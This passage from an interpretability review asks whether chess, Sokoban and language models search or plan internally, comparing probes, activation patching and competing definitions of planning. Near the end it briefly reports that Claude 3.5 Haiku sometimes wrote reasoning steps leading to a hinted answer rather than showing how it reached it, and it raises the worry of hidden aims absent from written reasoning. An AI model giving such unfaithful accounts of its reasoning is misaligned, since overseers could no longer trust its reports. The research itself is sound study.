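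The model does this for every point at once, and each merge can double the length of the paths it covers. After the first step, four merges could cover paths of sixteen steps, while the mark in the grid network moves only one square per layer. The trained models didn't always merge the largest sets available, so they didn't always achieve this doubling.

To identify the method, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention values, kept those that affected the answer, and worked out what information each one depended on. In a six-layer model trained on graphs on which simple shortcuts fail, a chain of merges explained between 92% and 99% of the answers, depending on how much lookahead the problem required. In an untrained model, it explained at most 5%.

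The activations contain sets of reachable points rather than separate routes, so the network does not score routes or discard one because another is better. Its final check for the goal could be called a score of one or zero, and breadth-first search on the nine-square board does little more. But breadth-first search checks partial routes as it builds them and stops at the goal, whereas the merging method also works out which points can be reached from points irrelevant to the question. This resembles filling in a lookup table for the whole graph and then reading one entry.

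This is search in the broad sense, because the model explores a space of possibilities it has never seen. Under the 2019 definition, it qualifies only if the final check counts as evaluation. It doesn't clearly meet Bush and colleagues' conditions, since it never forms a sequence of actions it could evaluate. Giving the links different lengths would make the task a better test. Knowing which points are reachable isn't enough to find the shortest path, so a model that solved this version would have to store lengths and compare them.

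The table scores each study by what it measured.

| Signature | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz | Saparov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidates | examples only | shown | not tested | two lines, in selected puzzles | sets of points, no routes |
| Predicted consequences | shown for the plan it follows | shown, one box at a time | shown for one line | weaker for later moves | reachable points |
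| Score | not identified | strength of a route | not identified | not identified | none |
| Comparison that discards | examples only | shown | not tested | only at the output | none |
| Repetition | plan changes over ticks | same weights every tick | not tested | same head at several distances | merging in successive layers |
| Effect on the action | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |

Only the 2025 Sokoban study has positive evidence in every row. It is also the only one that explains a network's choices mainly from its weights. This was feasible because the network is small and its channels have the same layout as the board.

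### What a failed probe leaves open

A network may have a signature even where this table has an empty cell, because a probe can find only the format that its designer thought of. Negative results can therefore mislead, as one did for the Sokoban network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues compared that network with A-star and tentatively concluded that it doesn't search. The 2025 study analysed the same trained network and found routes growing from several places in parallel, which the comparison with A-star wasn't suited to detect.

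In this network, the channels don't line up exactly with the board, and a value about one square may be stored a square or two away, so a probe that reads only the matching square would miss part of the plan. Bush and colleagues may have had the same problem with their own agent. In its first layer, widening the probe from one square to nine raised the F1 score for upward pushes from 0.80 to 0.92.

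A probe can also detect the right information but mislocate it. The 2024 probes for the agent's movements combined information from many channels. Editing the network with these probes produced the intended move 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for editing the channels directly. Relying on the probes alone would have made the plan seem to have little influence on the agent.

A small probe's failure is hard to interpret, but using a more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem. A probe flexible enough to read any format could also compute the plan from the board, so its success would be hard to interpret too. The raw-board scores show how quickly probes start computing the plan themselves, since the scores doubled when the probe was given nine squares instead of one.

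Jenner and colleagues knew which squares to test because each chess puzzle has one correct line and Leela had found it. If the network considers a bad line instead, researchers don't know which squares to test. Evidence of look-ahead therefore comes mainly from positions where the network succeeds, even though its mistakes might reveal more about how it compares options.

Saparov and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance. It reconstructs which attention operations the answer depends on, and the researchers interpret them afterwards. But they counted only merges and simple copies, so, as they acknowledge, the model may use other methods alongside merging. The procedure also needs so many runs that they applied it only to small models.

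A negative result from a probe would mean more if the same probe had first succeeded on a network known to search. An experimenter could set the weights of the same architecture by hand to run a known search, making several versions that store the candidates in different formats. If the probe finds the candidates in every version but finds none in the trained network, that counts against search in those formats. If it misses them in the hand-built versions, its failure on the trained network means very little.

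## When a network computes the right answer and plays another move

Finding the algorithm inside a network doesn't always tell you what the network does, though people who define search by internal computation often hope it will. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in 2025 and since revised, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek describe thousands of chess positions where knowing the algorithm isn't enough to predict the network's move. They studied the Leela policy network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead along the correct line.

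### Reading a move from every layer

The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and an output stage that turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each legal move. To read a move from an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens, setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing what remained to the output stage. They kept the rescaling that Leela applies to its activations within every layer, because the output stage is designed for activations that have gone through all of it.

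They then had the layers' readings play a tournament against one another, always choosing the most probable move.

| Reading taken after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 points, more than all the earlier layers combined. The leading move also changes between layers. In one mate-in-two puzzle that the network solves, the winning knight sacrifice first leads at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12 with 52%. The knight sacrifice then retakes the lead and finishes at 88%.

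In other puzzles, the right move leads at some layer and never recovers. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles.

### The forgotten puzzles

The researchers started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that were hard for a weaker network and in which the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. In 23,601 of them, Leela's final output was the correct first move. In another 8,648, the correct first move ranked highest at an earlier layer but not in the final output. For this second group, they also required that the full network could complete the combination once the first move was played, giving each later correct move a probability above 50%.

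Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

To check whether look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 positions suitable for patching, changing the activations on the third move's square reduced support for the correct first move by a larger amount than 95% of the same changes on random squares.

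Look-ahead could be present without causing the correct move to lead at an earlier layer. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 positions where look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13, and cut the attention link that Jenner and colleagues had identified, from the third move's square back to the first move's. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all 4,095 other links in the same attention head. Also cutting a second link that partly duplicates the first raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often the lead depended on look-ahead, since the information can take other routes. In the remaining positions, the correct move might have led because of a general tendency to favour checks and captures.

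The network's other output, which estimates the result of the game, also counts against the claim that it had fully worked out the win. On forgotten puzzles, this output gives an average winning chance of 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the correct move. But it learns to predict results under the network's own style of play. Averaging its estimates after each legal move, weighted by how likely the network is to play that move, gives 23.0%, close to the original 21.6%. The low estimate may therefore reflect the small chance that the network plays the winning move.

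### What the steering experiment shows

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was overriding the solutions. They used an old version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's favoured moves affected king safety and threats. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

They then used 10,000 positions from ordinary games played by computers to calculate a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Shifting layer 13's activations in the opposite direction recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles where the network had computed it but played another. Shifts in random directions recovered far fewer.

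On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those for which no layer reading had shown a solution. These percentages imply about 450 puzzles in the first group and 690 in the second, so roughly 280 of the gains came from forgotten puzzles and 240, nearly half, from puzzles that no layer had solved.

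The edit makes the network more willing to attack, which is usually right in a puzzle. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers checked whether their direction merely promotes such moves. Across 31 chess concepts, those that better distinguish these moves from others tend to steer the network better, but reducing the opponent's threats steers it better than that relationship predicts.

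The experiment is good evidence that a bias toward safety causes many of the failures. It doesn't show how the network implements that bias, or that the network had already worked out each recovered move. Sandmann and colleagues also judged the edit on puzzles, and those results may not carry over to whole games, since Miłosz and colleagues' network got better at puzzles but much worse at whole games.

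The training objective doesn't explain the failures. When run on the forgotten puzzles, Leela's training search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The last layer improves play overall. Removing it lowers the network's rating by 598 points, and the reduced network would score only about 3 points in 100 games against the full one. The bias probably helps in most games and hurts in these unusual positions.

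### Is a middle layer's reading an answer?

Applying the output stage to a middle layer gives the move the network would play if the later layers added nothing, which never happens in normal play. Training shapes a middle layer's activations for the layers after it, not for the output stage. The middle layers' ratings of around 1,000 could therefore mean that they favour weak moves, or that they hold good information in a format the output stage can't use.

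A puzzle also counts as forgotten if the correct move ranked first at any earlier layer. Early layers often rank captures and checks highly, and most of the solutions are captures or checks, so the correct move probably ranked first by accident in some of these puzzles.

The evidence is better for the 3,781 forgotten puzzles (43.7%) in which the correct move led at layer 13. In 63.4% of all forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the last layer's attention step and lost the lead only in the final feed-forward step. It seems fair to call the leading move at that point the network's provisional answer, because so little computation remains. That description is much more doubtful for a move that led only at layer 5.

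### Different verdicts on the same position

When a network computes the solution to a mate in two but plays another move, a mechanistic test shows that the network represents a later move and that this representation affects its output. A behavioural test shows that the network missed the mate. People who use different tests can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the network looked ahead.

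Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a network that searches and then discards the result has still searched, but knowing about the search no longer helps to predict its move. Bush and colleagues' definition requires the agent to act under the influence of its plans. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the look-ahead link lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore influences the probabilities but not the move the network plays, and their definition doesn't specify whether influencing the probabilities is enough.

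Guez and colleagues' criteria concern performance over many problems, so a few thousand selected failures wouldn't be enough to decide whether a network meets them. Under a definition based on results, the answer also depends on which system one judges. With its usual tree search, Leela finds the first move of 92.0% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine up to 128 positions, and 99.1% with up to 2,048.

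The opposite case is behaviour that looks planned without a planning mechanism, as with Lind's simulated ravens, which chose tools for later use without imagining the future. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the small language model Gemma-2-2B the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To test whether the model had chosen "habit" first and built the line toward it, the researchers looked for an earlier internal feature that pointed to "habit" and whose suppression changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They found none, and the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

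This negative result covers one small model and one way of dividing its activations into features. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, at the end of the first line, larger Gemma-3 models show stronger signs of the coming rhyme.

| | Mechanism found | Mechanism not found |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour looks planned** | The Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* solves more levels with extra thinking time, and its channels carry routes | Gemma-2-2B completes the rhyme, but Nainani and colleagues find no feature that meets their criteria |
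| **Behaviour does not look planned** | Leela misses the forgotten puzzles while its look-ahead still operates | Saparov and colleagues' untrained transformer cannot find paths, and merging explains at most 5% of its answers |

Each cell describes a network on a particular task, so one network can appear in more than one cell. Leela belongs in the top left on many of the puzzles it solves. The bottom right is hard to fill with a trained network, because failure doesn't show that the mechanism is missing. For example, *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers can't learn to predict shortest paths on small graphs, but we can't tell from this result what they compute. Two-layer transformers can learn the task, apparently with a spectral method, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph's links. Such a method doesn't need to list and compare routes, so these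 networks could also go in the top right.

### Can several mechanisms explain the same network?

The table lists "mechanism found" as a fact about the network, but several descriptions may fit the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

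The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the task by themselves, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates. The researchers also tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly when they swapped internal values between runs. Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

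Looser standards for a match make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also obtained perfect matches with untrained language models. Allowing only linear translations avoids this but, like a linear probe, can miss what the network represents non-linearly.

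Large models also contain alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits in the language model GPT-2 that identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each circuit got every test case right when run alone. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The loss of the 96 shared connections may explain the drop, but a circuit that works alone might also behave differently inside the full model.

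Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and the researchers could swap internal values between the two kinds of input. They concluded that the circuits carry out the same computation. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

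The kind of intervention matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but showed no sign of encoding the particular city. Leela's look-ahead passes a stricter test of this kind, since part of the evidence for it comes from copying in activations from an altered board.

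Researchers can test directly whether Leela's first move depends on where its third move lands, without identifying a unique circuit. A claim that a network runs a particular search with a particular objective is easier to challenge, because another description with a different objective might fit equally well. Bush and colleagues used probes on a Sokoban agent and suggested that it searches from both ends. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reached a similar description by reading channels and weights directly. That agreement is reassuring, but the two groups trained separate networks, and neither tested every alternative.

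Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. By that standard, "Leela looks ahead" is incomplete, because it predicts the wrong move on the forgotten puzzles unless we add the late bias toward safety.

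## How rival definitions of planning change the verdict on language models

Anthropic researchers found that their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, although they had set out to show that it does not. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that they had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the same line about grabbing a carrot that Nainani and colleagues later gave to Gemma-2-2B, and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

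The researchers had divided the model's activations into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

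The edits also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, which led to the phrase "like a". Without those features, the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". Making the same edits at other positions had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

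These experiments show that the model represented its last word early and wrote toward it, but not that it compared possible lines by how well each would turn out. Later definitions of planning mostly kept the first two requirements and left out the comparison.

### "An accountant" under each definition

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a much shorter example. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", the model needs some information about the noun before writing it.

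The weakest standard for planning requires only that a probe can read a later word from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict what comes next from a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They also had models continue a children's story by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But replacing all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal switched the story to that animal less than 10% of the time.

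*Where's the Plan?* separates these two kinds of evidence. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the later word there much better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a run with a different target redirects the output toward that target. The paper tests only rhymes, but the same test would work here: copy the activations at "is" from a run heading for "therapist" into a run with a different target, and check whether the model then writes "therapist". The definition does not require any particular result for the article.

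Nainani and colleagues require a feature whose top promoted outputs include the planned word. Subtracting that feature must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. In "an accountant", no token lies between the next token, "an", and the planned word, so the example fails the definition as written. They say elsewhere that their criteria work at any distance, including one token, so this exclusion is probably unintended.

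Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits the word (backward planning). A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already have a representation of "Austin" that causes it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning. In the "accountant" example, the representation has to cause the model to write "an" first, so both conditions can hold.

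Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little differently. In their definition, forward planning creates an early representation of some property of the later word, such as its rhyme, and backward planning uses that representation to choose the words in between. They count planning as successful if the representation influences the later word and the words in between make that word more likely, as "an" makes "accountant" more likely than "a" would.

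| Standard | What "an accountant" would need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Readable plan | A probe reads "accountant" at "is" | Passes if the probe succeeds |
| Causally active site, *Where's the Plan?* | Replacing the activations at "is" changes the noun | Untested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing the feature changes "an" and a token in between, and removes "accountant" | Fails as written |
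| Hanna and Ameisen | The feature causes both "accountant" and "an" | Passes in Qwen3-14B |
| Maar and colleagues | An early representation leads to "accountant", and "an" makes it likelier | Passes on a very similar task |
| Generate and evaluate | The model also represents a rival, such as "a bookkeeper", and scores both | No evidence |

### How good is the evidence for the article?

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The two smallest always produced "a", and only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Making those features five times as strong made "an" more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither edit had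 much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because models produce "a" by default.

The "accountant" feature promotes the word "an" mostly through other features, including some that promote a particular article, rather than directly. The effects were much weaker when the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed. When they added noun features like this one to the activations in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but rarely put an article before it.

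Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for another of the tasks, in which the model has to write "there is 1 dog" instead of "there are". Chinese uses different counting words for horses, bedrooms and paintings, and swapping features between ten Chinese sentences produced the expected counting word in up to 52% of cases. The Spanish task, choosing between "el" and "la", worked poorly, and few planning features were active in it.

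Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" and "whale". To steer a model from one noun to the other, they took its average activations on questions about the second noun, subtracted its average activations on questions about the first, and added the difference at the question mark. Steering toward a noun that takes "a" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often before they reached the noun.

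These results are good evidence that information about a coming noun affects whether the model writes "a" or "an". However, a rule such as "if the noun is 'accountant', write 'an'" would be enough to explain this. Such a rule requires the model to represent the coming noun, but not to predict what would happen if it wrote "a".

### One model, three verdicts on rhyme

Three of these papers tested Qwen3-8B on rhyming couplets, and their definitions lead to different conclusions.

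In *Where's the Plan?*, a probe at the line break was not clearly better at predicting the coming rhyme than a probe at the next position. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a line with another ending changed the rhyme to match in only 2% of completions. The same replacement at the last word of the first line changed it in 53%. By this test, the model has no causally active planning site at the line break.

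Maar and colleagues count the model as planning. They steered it toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line, and it often switched to that rhyme. To test backward planning, they took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the upcoming rhyme had influenced the earlier words.

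Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but no strong backward planning. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming in the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers then removed the last word from lines written with and without the edit, and had the edited model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines. If the model had built the edited lines toward the new rhyme, those lines should have made the rhyme easier to find.

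The last two results both fit a model that prepares for its rhyme only in the last few words. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the edit still pushed the model toward the new rhyme, which might have hidden a small amount of help from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight hint, such as "in the" before "night", would count. Their test may also pick up the topic of a line, because many words that rhyme with "night" concern light and darkness.

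Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence of such local preparation. When they strengthened a "night" feature as a model wrote ordinary prose, one story changed so that a girl "saw a cat in the night". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the edited texts contained the target word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent.

Where experimenters intervene matters. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is close to changing the word itself, so even a model that used the first line's rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would switch to the new rhyme. The line break is a better place to test because it comes after the rhyme word. Of the 14 models in *Where's the Plan?*, only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. Replacing the activations there in all layers changed its rhyme in 67% of completions, compared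 with at most 7% in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. *Where's the Plan?* traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. A model that doesn't carry the rhyme to the line break could still plan, but the plan would have to be somewhere else, such as at the rhyme word.

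Planning for a rhyme also differs from planning for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line toward "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These models may often select the sound first and the word later, whereas the Haiku experiments found features for particular words.

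### Scale, training and improvisation

The size at which planning first appears also depends on the definition. Maar and colleagues find it in models with one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find partial mechanisms for choosing articles at 4 to 8 billion parameters and reliable ones at 14 billion. *Where's the Plan?* finds no active site at the line break in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so size isn't enough by its definition.

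Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan late because planning takes a lot of resources and models first learn simpler ways to reduce error. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text might encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from whatever it wrote earlier.

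Whether Gemma-2-2B plans can vary from task to task. Nainani and colleagues call its carrot rhyme improvisation, because features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last word. Of 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fitted neither label.

In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. While it was predicting the comma after the list's name, a feature already pointed to the later "1". Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the resulting program failed its test.

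In another, less convincing case, the model was asked to compute a tetrahedral number and wrote n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the instructions say what to find, and a language model's activations can't depend on later text, so the feature can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing it may have disrupted something more general that the model needed later.

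Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to improve planning without creating it. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which hasn't had this training, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Maar and colleagues also got higher planning scores after instruction tuning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, however, the tuned models were much better at choosing "is", but the base models were slightly better at choosing "an".

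### Competing plans and the missing evaluation

The best evidence that language models represent alternatives comes from cases with two possible targets. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. On the tetrahedral task, the base version of Gemma-2-2B had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

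Both models therefore seem to have had more than one candidate. Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, they would also have to score the candidates against an objective. The experiments don't show why Haiku used "rabbit" rather than "habit", or whether it estimated what line each word would produce. It may have used "rabbit" because the word is closely associated with carrots. Suppressing one candidate would make the other more likely even if the model never compared them, as with Leela's two lines of play.

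To test whether the model evaluates possible endings, an experimenter could change the poem so that one ending still rhymes and fits the topic but is hard to reach in a sensible line. If the model dropped that ending at the line break, the experimenter could look inside the model for a prediction of the bad line and edit it. If the ending then returned, that would be much better evidence that the model chooses endings by their consequences.

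None of the four definitions requires a model to search over options and pick the best. Haiku's rhyme can therefore count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, even though it remains unproven that the model searches over possible lines and picks the best one.

There are good reasons to use the weaker standard. Maar and colleagues argue that a system could plan in a simpler, heuristic way even if taking the same time to produce every token rules out principled reasoning. People also have limited planning ability, but they plan ahead when they speak, and fairly simple programs can write rhyming verse. In this ordinary sense, planning a sentence means having some idea of where it is going.

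Hanna and Ameisen have a more practical reason for their definition. They worry that a model could pursue a hidden aim without mentioning it in its written reasoning. For someone monitoring the model, an unwritten target that shapes its text matters whether or not the model considered other targets. Experimenters can also check whether a model meets their definition by editing its activations. Nainani and colleagues also wanted a definition that an experiment could refute, and they don't present theirs as complete.

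This defence of the definition is reasonable as long as nobody uses the results to support a stronger claim. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming shows that a model can prepare for a word, but it doesn't show that the model can weigh the consequences of different actions.

### Does written reasoning count?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might list three approaches to a problem, work out where each leads, reject two and use the third. The text then contains candidates, predicted consequences and a choice. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit when it appears in the output and implicit when it exists only in the activations.

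Whether a language model's written reasoning counts as search inside the network depends on whether the text is part of the system. The text carries intermediate results from one pass to the next, much as memory does for the recurrent Sokoban agents. If that memory is part of the agent, the text is arguably part of the system too. But each pass may only write the next step of a familiar procedure, and the model may be unable to compare options without the text. It is clearer to call this search by the model and text together, and to keep "inside the network" for comparisons made in the activations.

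The written steps may also give a false picture of how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this could be latent planning, because an unwritten target influenced the words before it.

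A small experiment with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, tested how much choosing a model can do without writing. Each option was a position and a list of digits, counting positions from zero, and the model had to pick the option with the largest digit at its position. For example:

| Option | Position | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
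| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The answer is C. Both models did best when they could explain their reasoning first. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the options, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Neither could do the task if the instructions came after the options.

The order of the task and the options matters because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. If the task comes first, the model can compute each option's value as it processes that option, then compare the values at the end. If the task comes after the options, the model has to evaluate them all in the few positions left. To do that at a single position, it would need a separate copy of the weights that evaluate an option for each one.

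The models also had trouble finding the value of a single option when the instructions came last, so comparing options may not have been what they failed at. Both models are far behind current ones, and the results don't show what newer models can do in one pass.

Hanna and Ameisen's dog example is a more recent, though simpler, measurement of how well models solve a problem in steps without writing them down. They turned off written reasoning and gave the models 360 short problems, such as one where there are two cats and one goes away. The model then had to continue the sentence "Now, there". It had to do the subtraction before writing the number, because the result determined whether the verb should be "is" or "are". The Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more chose the right verb every time. The smaller ones could subtract but often failed to use the result early enough, and wrote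 sentences like "there are 1 dog".
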